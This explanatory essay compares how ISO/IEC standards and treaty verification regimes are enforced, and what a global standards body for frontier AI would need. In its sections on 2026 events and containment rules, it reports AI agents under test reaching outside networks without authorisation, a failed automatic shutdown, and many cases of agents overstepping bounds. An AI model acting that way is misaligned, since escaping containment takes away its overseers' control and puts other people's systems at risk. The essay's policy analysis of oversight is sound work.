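# Enforcement by international standards bodies and by treaty verification regimes, and what a global frontier AI standards body would need

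## What would a global standards body for frontier AI have to enforce, and against whom?

A global standards body for frontier AI would set safety and security rules for the most capable AI models and have some means of getting developers to follow them. No such body exists yet, but two kinds of existing institution serve as templates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards that firms around the world follow, although neither can inspect or punish anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites under treaties to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it depends on other governments to act on a violation. Whether either template suits AI depends on what the rules would require and who would have to obey them.

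Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. The British government's definition, which *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) adopts, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because such definitions are relative, a model can drop off the frontier within a year without changing, as better ones appear. This is a problem for lawmakers, since a firm has to know whether a rule applies to it. When the Australian government announced a frontier AI law in November 2026, it described its target as the most sophisticated models of the day. It gave no threshold for deciding which companies or models the law covers, as the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points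 out.

In what follows, a standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets requirements or methods for common and repeated use. A standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains such documents, whether or not it can make anyone follow them. ISO and IEC, in a definition reproduced by HZN, the Croatian Standards Institute, define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines it similarly but adds that compliance is voluntary. If compliance is compulsory, trade lawyers call the document a "technical regulation" instead, according to a 2022 handbook from ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. People who discuss AI seldom keep to this usage, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes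 in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that it is often unclear what they mean by "standard". Much of what they have in mind belongs to a wider class that HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* calls "normative documents", which includes codes of practice and regulations.

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, auditing and certification that show whether a product, firm or process meets a standard. Certification is a third party's written assurance that something conforms to the requirements, according to the ISO/IEC wording in the Organization of American States (OAS) dictionary of trade terms. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifier or laboratory is competent to do the work.

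The counterpart in treaty law is a verification regime, which consists of the declarations, monitoring and inspections that the parties use to check one another's compliance. Verification has to reassure a rival government, whereas a certificate reassures a customer, who can usually buy elsewhere. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe its purpose as letting countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that the others are keeping theirs.

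### The five steps of enforcement

Enforcement requires five things: a rule, access to evidence, detection of a breach, a finding, and a consequence. A restaurant hygiene inspection includes all five. Suppose the rule is that the kitchen must keep cooked meat below 8 °C. The inspector has access because the law lets her enter unannounced during opening hours and open the refrigerator. She detects a breach when she puts a thermometer into the meat and reads 14 °C. So far she has only a measurement, and the owner may object that the refrigerator broke down an hour ago. She makes a finding when she weighs that excuse and signs a report, with the city's authority, that the restaurant broke the code. The consequence might be a fine, a low rating on the door or a closed kitchen.

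If one step is missing, the others lose much of their value. If an inspector has to announce her visit a week ahead, the owner has time to chill the meat before she arrives. And if nobody acts on her report, the owner can carry on as before, even if her temperature readings were accurate.

Different organisations can perform the five steps. Parliament may write the hygiene code, a private laboratory may test the samples and a court may impose the fine. Some of the heaviest consequences come from organisations with no official role, such as a delivery company that drops every restaurant below a certain rating. The delivery company is a gatekeeper, meaning a state or company that controls access to something the regulated party needs. For an AI developer, the gatekeeper could be a country with a large market or a supplier of chips.

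Several organisations already share enforcement of one AI standard in this way: ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It asks companies to assign responsibility for their AI systems, assess the risks, document decisions and monitor performance. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies carry out the audits under a second standard, written for auditors and published in 2025, and accreditation services vet the certification bodies. Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026. Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks on nuclear material, divide the work differently. The agency's inspectors gain access and look for breaches, while states decide on any penalty.

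Much recent guidance on frontier AI sets out rules but not how to enforce them. In October 2026 three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is developing best practice that could later feed into formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to mandate requirements. Such documents can still be useful, because developers have to agree on what good containment looks like before anyone can check for it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* argues that technical standards in general can define what a system must do and what evidence it must leave behind, but governments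 have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalty is.

### Firms and states

Standards apply to firms and their products, while treaties bind only the states that join them. For a treaty to change what a company does, each government has to turn its promise into national law and then apply that law. This is relatively easy in nuclear power, because governments own or license the plants. Frontier AI developers, however, are mostly private companies, and they wrote many of the safety rules they follow.

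A global standards body would have few frontier developers to enforce its rules against. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as help with biological weapons, and commits itself to precautions. Nine of the companies belong to American groups, one each comes from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and none is Chinese. Biometric Update notes that most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so these self-imposed policies leave out much of the industry in one of the two countries that matter most.

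Only a few firms develop frontier AI, which should make a standards body's work easier because it would have few sites to watch. But these firms are concentrated in the United States and China, whose governments hold most of the legal power over them. A body without the backing of either government would need some other way to make the firms comply.

In June 2026 a US government directive showed how much power a home government has. It required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. No international organisation could have issued that directive. A home government can also shut out foreign evaluators. Until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from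 giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

National law is therefore the most direct way to reach a developer. California and the European Union already impose binding duties on developers of frontier models. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on three proposals in Washington, one still a discussion draft, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A treaty could oblige its parties to pass similar laws and to let an outside body check how they apply them.

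The other way to enforce rules on a developer is through access to a market. Australia has no direct power over a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can set conditions for doing business in Australia. Its plan of November 2026 would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. According to Piper Alderman, these companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator would impose "significant penalties" on those that do not.

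A market rule has weaknesses that a home government's law does not. Its force depends on how much the firm wants to sell in that country, so a small economy acting alone may find that the firm chooses to stay away. Australian inspectors would still have no right under Australian law to enter an American data centre. And a model that a developer is still testing, or keeps for its own use, is not on the market, although the firm may have other products there that it does not want to lose.

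### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2026, models under development reached outside computer systems without authorisation while being tested as AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's survey of September. Calls for common standards followed within weeks. OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces to a proposal for a counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That authority oversees American brokers and is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members. On 21 September,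 22 political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China did not sign. Britain and France did not either, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee containment and incident reporting.

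Some prominent people disagree. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, did not sign the scientists' letter and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. He may well be right about the cause, but technical standards are commonly used to prevent engineering failures, so his view is a stronger argument against alarm than against a containment rule. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, instead distrusted AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt by the leading firms to keep competitors out. His concern matters when deciding who should write the rules.

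### What the rules might require

An inspector would have nothing to look for if the rule were simply to develop AI safely. Shih and colleagues write of turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and some of the rules under discussion are much easier to turn into such claims than others.

Testing before release is the most familiar of these requirements. The leaders' call would make it mandatory, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Releases are public and dated, so outsiders can find out fairly easily whether an evaluation came first. It is harder to judge the quality of the evaluation, which depends on how much of the model the evaluators could examine and for how long. Detecting a skipped evaluation also achieves little by itself. In September 2026 Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute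 for testing before release. The company said so openly and faced no penalty, because the British arrangement is voluntary.

A rule on the security of model weights would deal with theft. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. At expert panels summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants treated such theft as a strategic and geopolitical risk, since a wide range of actors could adapt a stolen model or turn it into a weapon. Developers cannot recall weights once they lose control of them. An auditor can examine locks, access lists and network defences, much as certifiers do for other standards, but cannot easily establish that no one has copied the weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

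The events of 2026 drew attention to one rule in particular, containment during testing. The scientists' letter calls for developers to keep frontier models cut off from external networks at first, under independent oversight. The American practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming containment before agents resume work. All of this happens continuously inside the laboratory, long before there is a product to inspect. A yearly auditor would see the written procedure and perhaps a demonstration, which would not establish that the procedure works under strain. Fladgate records a case in September in which the automatic shutdown did not work, and more than two hours passed before engineers halted the model manually.

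*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after they discover an incident. Anyone who knows the times of discovery and notification can check whether a developer met the deadline. Unreported incidents are harder to catch because the developer may be the only party that knows about them. The rule also needs a threshold for which incidents must be reported. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents overstepped acceptable bounds, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites, and an agency that received all of them within a day could hardly read them. Australia's review of an intrusion into a government health website recommended considering mandatory, time-bound reporting and exploring protections for those who report, so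 that firms are not worse off for reporting an incident than for staying silent.

Limits on training would be the most restrictive rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping access to current, safe applications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many who signed an open letter on the subject did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the ability to slow down at some point, with support from a third party. A limit could be written as a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A cap has the advantage of being a number, and very large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are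 hard to hide completely. But an outsider who sees a data centre running at full power cannot tell from that alone whether it is training a new model or serving customers of an old one. Developers and governments would also be more tempted to break a cap than the other rules, because secretly exceeding it could give them a lead over everyone who complied.

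## Why do firms and governments follow ISO and IEC standards that bind nobody?

ISO and IEC are associations of national standards bodies. No treaty created them, and their votes create no obligations under international law. Each country has one member, which may be a private association, such as ANSI in the United States, or a government agency, such as the Standardization Administration of China. A company that ignores an ISO standard breaks no promise to ISO, and neither does its government. Many companies and governments follow the standards anyway because customers, insurers, lawmakers or trading partners make it expensive not to, and the pressure to comply with a given standard depends on which of these groups adopt it.

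### From proposal to publication

Under the joint ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), most new standards begin with a proposal from a national body. The countries that have chosen to take an active part in the relevant committee, known as P-members, then vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting have to approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, have to supply experts. The experts then write a draft in a working group. National bodies appoint them, but they take part in a personal capacity.

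The committee has at least eight weeks to comment on the draft. Its leaders then judge whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. Every national body, including those that took no part in the drafting, may then vote during a 12-week period. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards, a final draft normally goes to a second vote, which lasts six weeks.

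To pass either of these votes, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If 30 P-members vote, 22 for and 8 against, the draft meets the first threshold with 73 per cent in favour but fails the second with 27 per cent against. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 20 per cent and the draft passes. Each country has one vote, so other countries could outvote the United States and China, where most frontier developers are.

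A standard typically takes about three years. The ballots and the comment period take 38 weeks at their default lengths, and drafting and answering comments take up most of the remaining time. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, although a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year.

### How markets make a standard stick

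Compatibility is the simplest reason to follow a standard. ISO/IEC 7810 fixes the size of a bank card, and if a bank chose another size, cash machines would reject its cards. The more cards and machines follow the standard, the more a bank loses by departing from it, which economists call a network effect. Nobody has to inspect the bank, because the breach shows at once and the bank itself bears the cost.

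Other standards deal with qualities that a buyer cannot easily see. A hospital that stores records with a cloud company cannot judge the company's security, so it may ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Once the contract requires the certificate, the cloud company has a legal duty to the hospital to hold it, though it has none to ISO. Large buyers often extend such terms to their suppliers' suppliers. But buyers ask for what protects them and have less reason to pay for protecting anyone else.

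Governments also buy a great deal, and their tenders can require compliance with a standard, just as private contracts can. A company that does not want the government's business can ignore the tender. Parties to the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on government procurement are supposed to base their technical specifications on international standards where these exist.

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing harm, because they pay for it. In the 1890s American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became UL, now a large certifier of electrical goods, because faulty wiring was causing fires in buildings they covered. An insurer can refuse cover to a firm that does not follow a standard, or charge it more. Liability law adds to this pressure, because a judge deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care may treat a widely used standard as evidence of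 what a careful manufacturer does. Following the standard does not guarantee a successful defence, but ignoring it makes a defence harder.

### How a standard enters the law

A legislature can make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it. If a building code requires wiring to comply with a particular IEC standard, an electrician who departs from the standard breaks the code and faces its penalties. The drafters must choose between citing a dated edition, which may leave an obsolete rule in force, and citing whichever edition is current, which lets a private committee change the law without a vote in parliament. That choice would be awkward for frontier AI, where a useful rule might need revision every year.

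The European Union uses a softer arrangement. Since 1985 its product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. The Commission checks each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a manufacturer following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets the law.

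This gives firms a strong reason to follow a formally voluntary standard. It also gives the standard a legal status that its private authors do not fully control. In its 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development closely. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in giving the public access to such standards. Standards bodies earn money by selling their standards, so giving them legal force can reduce the sales that fund drafting.

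Trade law extends the influence of standards to governments that never chose to cite them. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that writes a compulsory product rule must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete. It may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for instance because of the local climate or a fundamental technological problem. Governments also have an incentive to comply, because under Article 2.5 a rule that accords with the international standard and serves an objective named in the agreement, such as safety or national security, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another government can still try to rebut that presumption.

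### The sardine dispute

A dispute over canned fish showed what Article 2.4 could do. In 1989 the European Community, the EU's predecessor in trade matters, reserved the name "sardines" for products made from *Sardina pilchardus*, a fish of the North Atlantic, Mediterranean and Black Sea. Peru exported *Sardinops sagax*, a similar fish from the eastern Pacific. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies, had addressed the naming question in 1978. Its standard, Codex Stan 94, allowed canners to sell other listed species as "X sardines" (Matsushita 2003, *ＥＣの鰯の表示*). The qualifying word had to fit the law and custom of the country of sale and must not mislead consumers.

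Codex could not make Europe accept this, but Peru could take Europe to the WTO. In March 2001, Peru asked for consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute. According to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a summary by the US trade representative's office, Peru relied on the Codex standard to argue that the European rule was an unjustifiable barrier to trade.

Europe argued in part that Codex Stan 94 should not count because an international standard needed consensus and only a small number of countries had approved this one, as Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* reported. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, ruling that a standard from a recognised body does not need consensus to fall under Article 2.4, according to a summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental treaties. It also didn't matter that the European rule was older than the WTO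 agreement, because the rule was still in force.

The judges found that Europe had not used the standard as a basis for its own rule, since the rule prohibited a name that the standard allowed. They then considered whether the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for Europe's aims, which included protecting consumers from confusion. The Appellate Body placed the burden of proof on Peru, which favoured Europe, but found that Peru had met it. A label such as "Pacific sardines" could tell shoppers what was in the tin. WTO members adopted the ruling in October 2002, and Europe amended its rule the next year.

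Of the five steps, Codex supplied the rule, and the WTO supplied the finding and the threat of a consequence. Access and detection were easy because Europe had published its regulation. Europe lost because its rule was stricter than the Codex standard. A country with no rule on sardine labels would have had nothing to defend under Article 2.4, so the case does not show that trade law makes governments impose international standards. For AI, a weak international standard could make a strong national law harder to defend, although a government could reply that the standard was ineffective for protecting safety or national security.

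In a later case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard has to come from a body open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. ISO and IEC probably meet this condition, but a standards body that three American AI companies set up for themselves would not, unless they opened its membership. The mechanism has also been somewhat weaker since December 2019, because vacancies have prevented the Appellate Body from hearing appeals. A government that loses at the first stage can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

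### What the AI standards require

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through SC 42, a subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology. Its most prominent standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI rather than any particular model. The organisation's leaders must adopt an AI policy. They decide which risks are acceptable, assess their systems against those criteria, and separately assess the effects on individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, such as procedures for data quality and for reporting concerns. The organisation must state which controls it uses and justify omitting the others. It then audits itself, reviews the results and corrects any problems.

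All of this could improve how a company runs its AI work, and an auditor can check most of it from documents and interviews. But the standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities or set a maximum failure rate. Each developer sets its own criteria, so two developers could comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

The draft ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, deals more directly with the models themselves. Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers, and red teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour. Agreed methods would help a customer or regulator compare results from different laboratories, but somebody would still have to decide what result is good enough to release a model. Tests of a model's answers also give limited information about whether an agent can escape its test environment, and none about how well the developer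 guards the weights.

The European standards for the AI Act have more legal force but have been slow to arrive. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission asked the two bodies for standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

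The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable because its definition of risk and its overall objective differed from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and its purpose is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can manage risks to its own objectives well and still leave other people at risk of harm.

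CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for organisations that provide AI systems, mainly systems the Act classes as high-risk (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). They adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). That was more than five years after JTC 21 began work. A companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft open for comment in May.

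Lawmakers ended up waiting for the standards committees. The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, due to begin in August 2026, by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the delay to missing standards and to delays in appointing national authorities. When Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, proposed the postponement, she said that standards and guidelines should be ready before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

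The Act did not strictly depend on the standards, since companies may show compliance in other ways. A member of JTC 21 who also advises companies writes in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian opinion piece, that the Act does not require certification to an ISO standard, only evidence that a firm has taken risk, rights and human oversight seriously. But a firm that must judge for itself how much evidence is enough faces more uncertainty, and the EU was unwilling to impose that on everyone at once.

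None of these standards covers the Act's rules for frontier models. The Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models fall under a separate chapter, which regulates them according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A frontier developer that also provides a high-risk system may be subject to both sets of rules, but complying with EN 18286 would not create a presumption that its model is safe to release.

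### Speed, participation and process

A model can drop off the frontier within a year. If a committee started work on a containment standard today and took three years, several generations of models might be superseded before it was published. The first edition can then stay unchanged for up to five years before a compulsory review, although the committee may revise it sooner.

ISO and IEC do have faster kinds of document. When a subject is still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements. Its proposal goes through the usual ballot, but the draft then needs only one compulsory vote, which lasts eight weeks and requires a two-thirds majority. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority. It can also be an existing document from an outside organisation, and the committee's chair can then start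 the eight-week ballot directly. If Britain's AI Security Institute or a group of developers wrote a good containment procedure, ISO could in principle adopt it within months. A committee can also ask for a maintenance agency to keep a standard up to date if it needs frequent changes.

These routes largely solve the problem of slow ballots, but they do less about disagreement, which takes up much of the time in an ordinary project. The Commission's review of the European drafts found gaps in their content that a shorter ballot would not have filled. Fast documents also have less authority. A Publicly Available Specification expires after six years at most unless ISO and IEC turn it into something else, and competing ones may exist on the same subject, so a developer could choose whichever suited it best. It is also uncertain whether such a document would count as an international standard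 under Article 2.4, although the sardine ruling removed the objection that it lacked consensus.

Participation is a harder problem. National bodies vote, but writing the drafts takes time and expertise, and large companies have more of both. Outside organisations can comment and send experts but cannot vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the European work on AI. The Commission replied that industry's role was reasonable because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

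That figure is difficult to check. The Commission holds no official statistics on it, and the committee's membership list does not show who employs each expert. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, because a company that pays someone to draft full time can have more influence than several volunteers who attend now and then. The EU subsidises consumer, trade union and other groups to take part, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC across all its standards work. The Commission accepts that the long procedures are still a burden for these groups. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of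 EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The imbalance could be worse for frontier AI because a handful of laboratories hold most of the knowledge about how the largest models behave in training. Without staff from these laboratories, a committee might write rules that do not work, but if those staff dominate it, they might choose rules that their employers can easily meet. Government institutes that test frontier models can supply some independent expertise, provided the laboratories give them enough access to acquire it.

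The objection to management standards is that they require a process rather than specific safeguards. Their defenders can argue that nobody yet knows what numerical limits to set for AI, and that a process for finding and recording risks is the sensible place to start. This is a fair description of much of the field, but it applies less well to containment, where a standard could already require specific things, such as no external network connection during certain tests and a shutdown mechanism that works within a stated time. An inspector can check these requirements directly, whereas a certified management process may lead to strong containment in one laboratory and weak containment in another.

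### Which channels could work for frontier AI

The need for compatibility could spread some useful standards, such as a common format for incident reports or for logs of an agent's actions. It helps little with containment, because a laboratory that tests its agents carelessly can still sell a model that works with everyone's software.

Private buyers can compare models on price and performance but cannot see how well a developer protects its weights. A certificate would help them judge risks to themselves, such as a leak of their data. But much of the potential harm falls on other people. Criminals could use a stolen model to attack a hospital that was never the developer's customer. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for precautions that mostly protect strangers, and they have even less influence over a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

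Liability can correct part of this by making the developer pay for harm to strangers, which would give its insurer a reason to demand good practice. It suits damage that a victim can trace and a court can value, such as an agent breaking into another company's network during a test. A published containment standard would help the court decide whether the developer had been careless. Liability is much weaker against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and no insurer would cover an unlimited loss. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base their prices.

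Public procurement is more promising, because governments have reason to care about harm to people who are not customers. A government could buy only from developers that follow a containment standard in all their laboratories, including for models they never sell. But it would have to refuse the most capable model if its developer did not comply, and a defence ministry might find that difficult.

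Citation in law is the strongest of these channels because it does not depend on what customers want and can apply before a model goes on sale. The EU's presumption of conformity looks better suited to frontier AI than a rigid citation, since it gives developers a clear way to comply while allowing them to use a better method. It still needs a law that imposes real duties and a standard precise enough to check compliance against. Trade law could then encourage other countries to align their rules, but only to a limited extent. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, while customers mostly reach frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. The agreement also would not oblige the United States or China to regulate their developers. But both countries take part in SC 42, so both would have helped write any containment standard from that committee, and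 either could cite it in its own law without first signing a treaty with the other.

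## What happens when someone breaks an ISO or IEC standard?

ISO does almost nothing when a company breaks one of its standards, because it neither inspects nor certifies companies. It asks people who doubt a company's certificate to complain to the certifier. If the certifier does not settle the complaint, they can email ISO, which promises a reply within 14 days and can help the two sides talk, but does not guarantee a resolution.

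A public authority can act on the breach if a law requires the standard, and the customer can if a contract requires it. Most other cases involve a certificate, and a chain of organisations outside ISO handles them.

### The chain behind a certificate

The company chooses a certification body, pays its fees and signs a contract that gives the auditors access to its records, staff and premises. The auditors return every year and carry out a fuller recertification audit in the third. When they find an unmet requirement, they record a "nonconformity" with the evidence for it and agree a deadline for the company's response. These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many of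 the standard's clauses.

A company that corrects the problem in time keeps its certificate. Otherwise, the certifier can suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid. *Understanding the status of your certification*, by the large British certifier BSI, lists grounds for suspension that include persistent or serious failure to meet the requirements and refusal to allow audits on schedule. If the company still does not resolve the problem, BSI withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers. The damage then depends on how many of the company's customers insist on a certificate.

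Outsiders learn little when a company breaks a standard. The audit report goes to the company, and the certifier must keep almost everything else confidential. Accredited certifiers must upload their certificates to a public database, IAF CertSearch, and UKAS, Britain's accreditation service, reminded them in 2024 that the deadline was 26 October. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) describes alerts that tell buyers when a supplier's status changes. Suspended certificates remain visible to the public, according to IAF CertSearch's *Certification Status*, so a buyer can learn that a certificate was suspended but not why. In September 2026, NSAI's *Search for a Certified Company*, the register of an Irish certifier, listed 7,520 certificates for the year, along with 336 withdrawn, 227 revoked and 23 suspended. It gave no reasons, and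 a company can lose a certificate because it closed down or stopped paying, so these totals don't show how many companies broke a standard.

The certifier in turn pays fees to an accreditation body, which assesses its competence and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. Suspensions usually last up to three months, or up to nine in exceptional cases, according to UKAS's *Sanctions*. A certifier that fails to fix the problem loses its accreditation and has to apply again from the start. ANAB's *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information* sets out a separate American policy for certifiers that lie, hide information or deliberately break the rules. UKAS publishes the names of sanctioned organisations, but its confidentiality agreements prevent it from giving the reasons. Certificates issued before a sanction normally remain valid unless it turns out that the certifier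 issued them incorrectly, so a company with a careless certifier can keep its certificate for some time after the certifier loses its accreditation.

Certifiers can also avoid this supervision entirely, because they can choose not to seek accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. A regulator can address this by accepting only accredited certificates, and Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers a model clause. Global ACI is the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, which replaced two older associations on 1 January 2026. It already had 159 members by October 2025, including regional groups and other interested organisations, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

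Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation. APAC (2026), the association for the Asia Pacific region, requires an evaluation at least every four years. A team from other accreditation bodies reviews the host body's documents and watches it assess a certifier or laboratory. The host pays for the team's travel and hotels, while the evaluators' employers donate their time. If the host fails, APAC can suspend its recognition, normally for up to six months, or withdraw it. Withdrawal also ends the host's membership in APAC, and the host normally has to wait two years to reapply. APAC informs the other members of the recognition arrangement, and the host has to tell its certifiers and laboratories, but the evaluation report is generally not public.

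Peer evaluators have their own conflict of interest, since their employers will be evaluated by colleagues from the same small community. APAC tries to limit this by avoiding the same team leader twice in a row and by discouraging two bodies from evaluating each other within a short period. Peer evaluators are also several steps removed from the companies being certified. An evaluator watching an accreditor assess a certifier may learn whether the certifier's files are in order, but is unlikely to discover that one of the certifier's clients has been lying.

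### How the IEC differs

The IEC goes further than ISO by running its own conformity assessment systems. IECEE covers electrical equipment such as kettles and power tools. IECEx covers equipment for places where gas or dust could explode, such as refineries. The IEC sets the rules and administers the systems, but manufacturers pay national certification bodies and laboratories to do the testing.

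Under IECEE's main scheme, a laboratory in one member country tests a sample of a manufacturer's kettle against the relevant IEC standard. A certification body in that country then issues a test certificate, which certification bodies in other member countries use when deciding whether to grant their own national marks. They may ask for extra tests where national rules differ, for instance on plugs or voltage. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to take part because it avoids repeating the whole set of tests in every market.

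IECEx checks both a sample of the product and the factory that makes it. A laboratory might ignite gas inside a motor's housing to see whether the flame escapes. Auditors then visit the factory to check whether it can keep making motors to the same design, and they return periodically. Anyone can look up the certificate and its status online. Peer assessors examine the certification bodies and laboratories in the system, which can be removed if they fall short.

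Unlike ISO, the IEC therefore controls who may issue certificates in its name. It still cannot order a dangerous kettle withdrawn from sale, because that power belongs to national authorities. Its systems also depend on standards with a clear pass mark, such as whether a flame escapes during a test. SC 42's AI standards have no such mark for dangerous capabilities, so an IEC-style system for frontier AI would first need standards that set one.

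### What an AI certificate covers

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM have certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, according to CEPA. Their auditors are supposed to follow ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI requirements to the general rules for certifiers.

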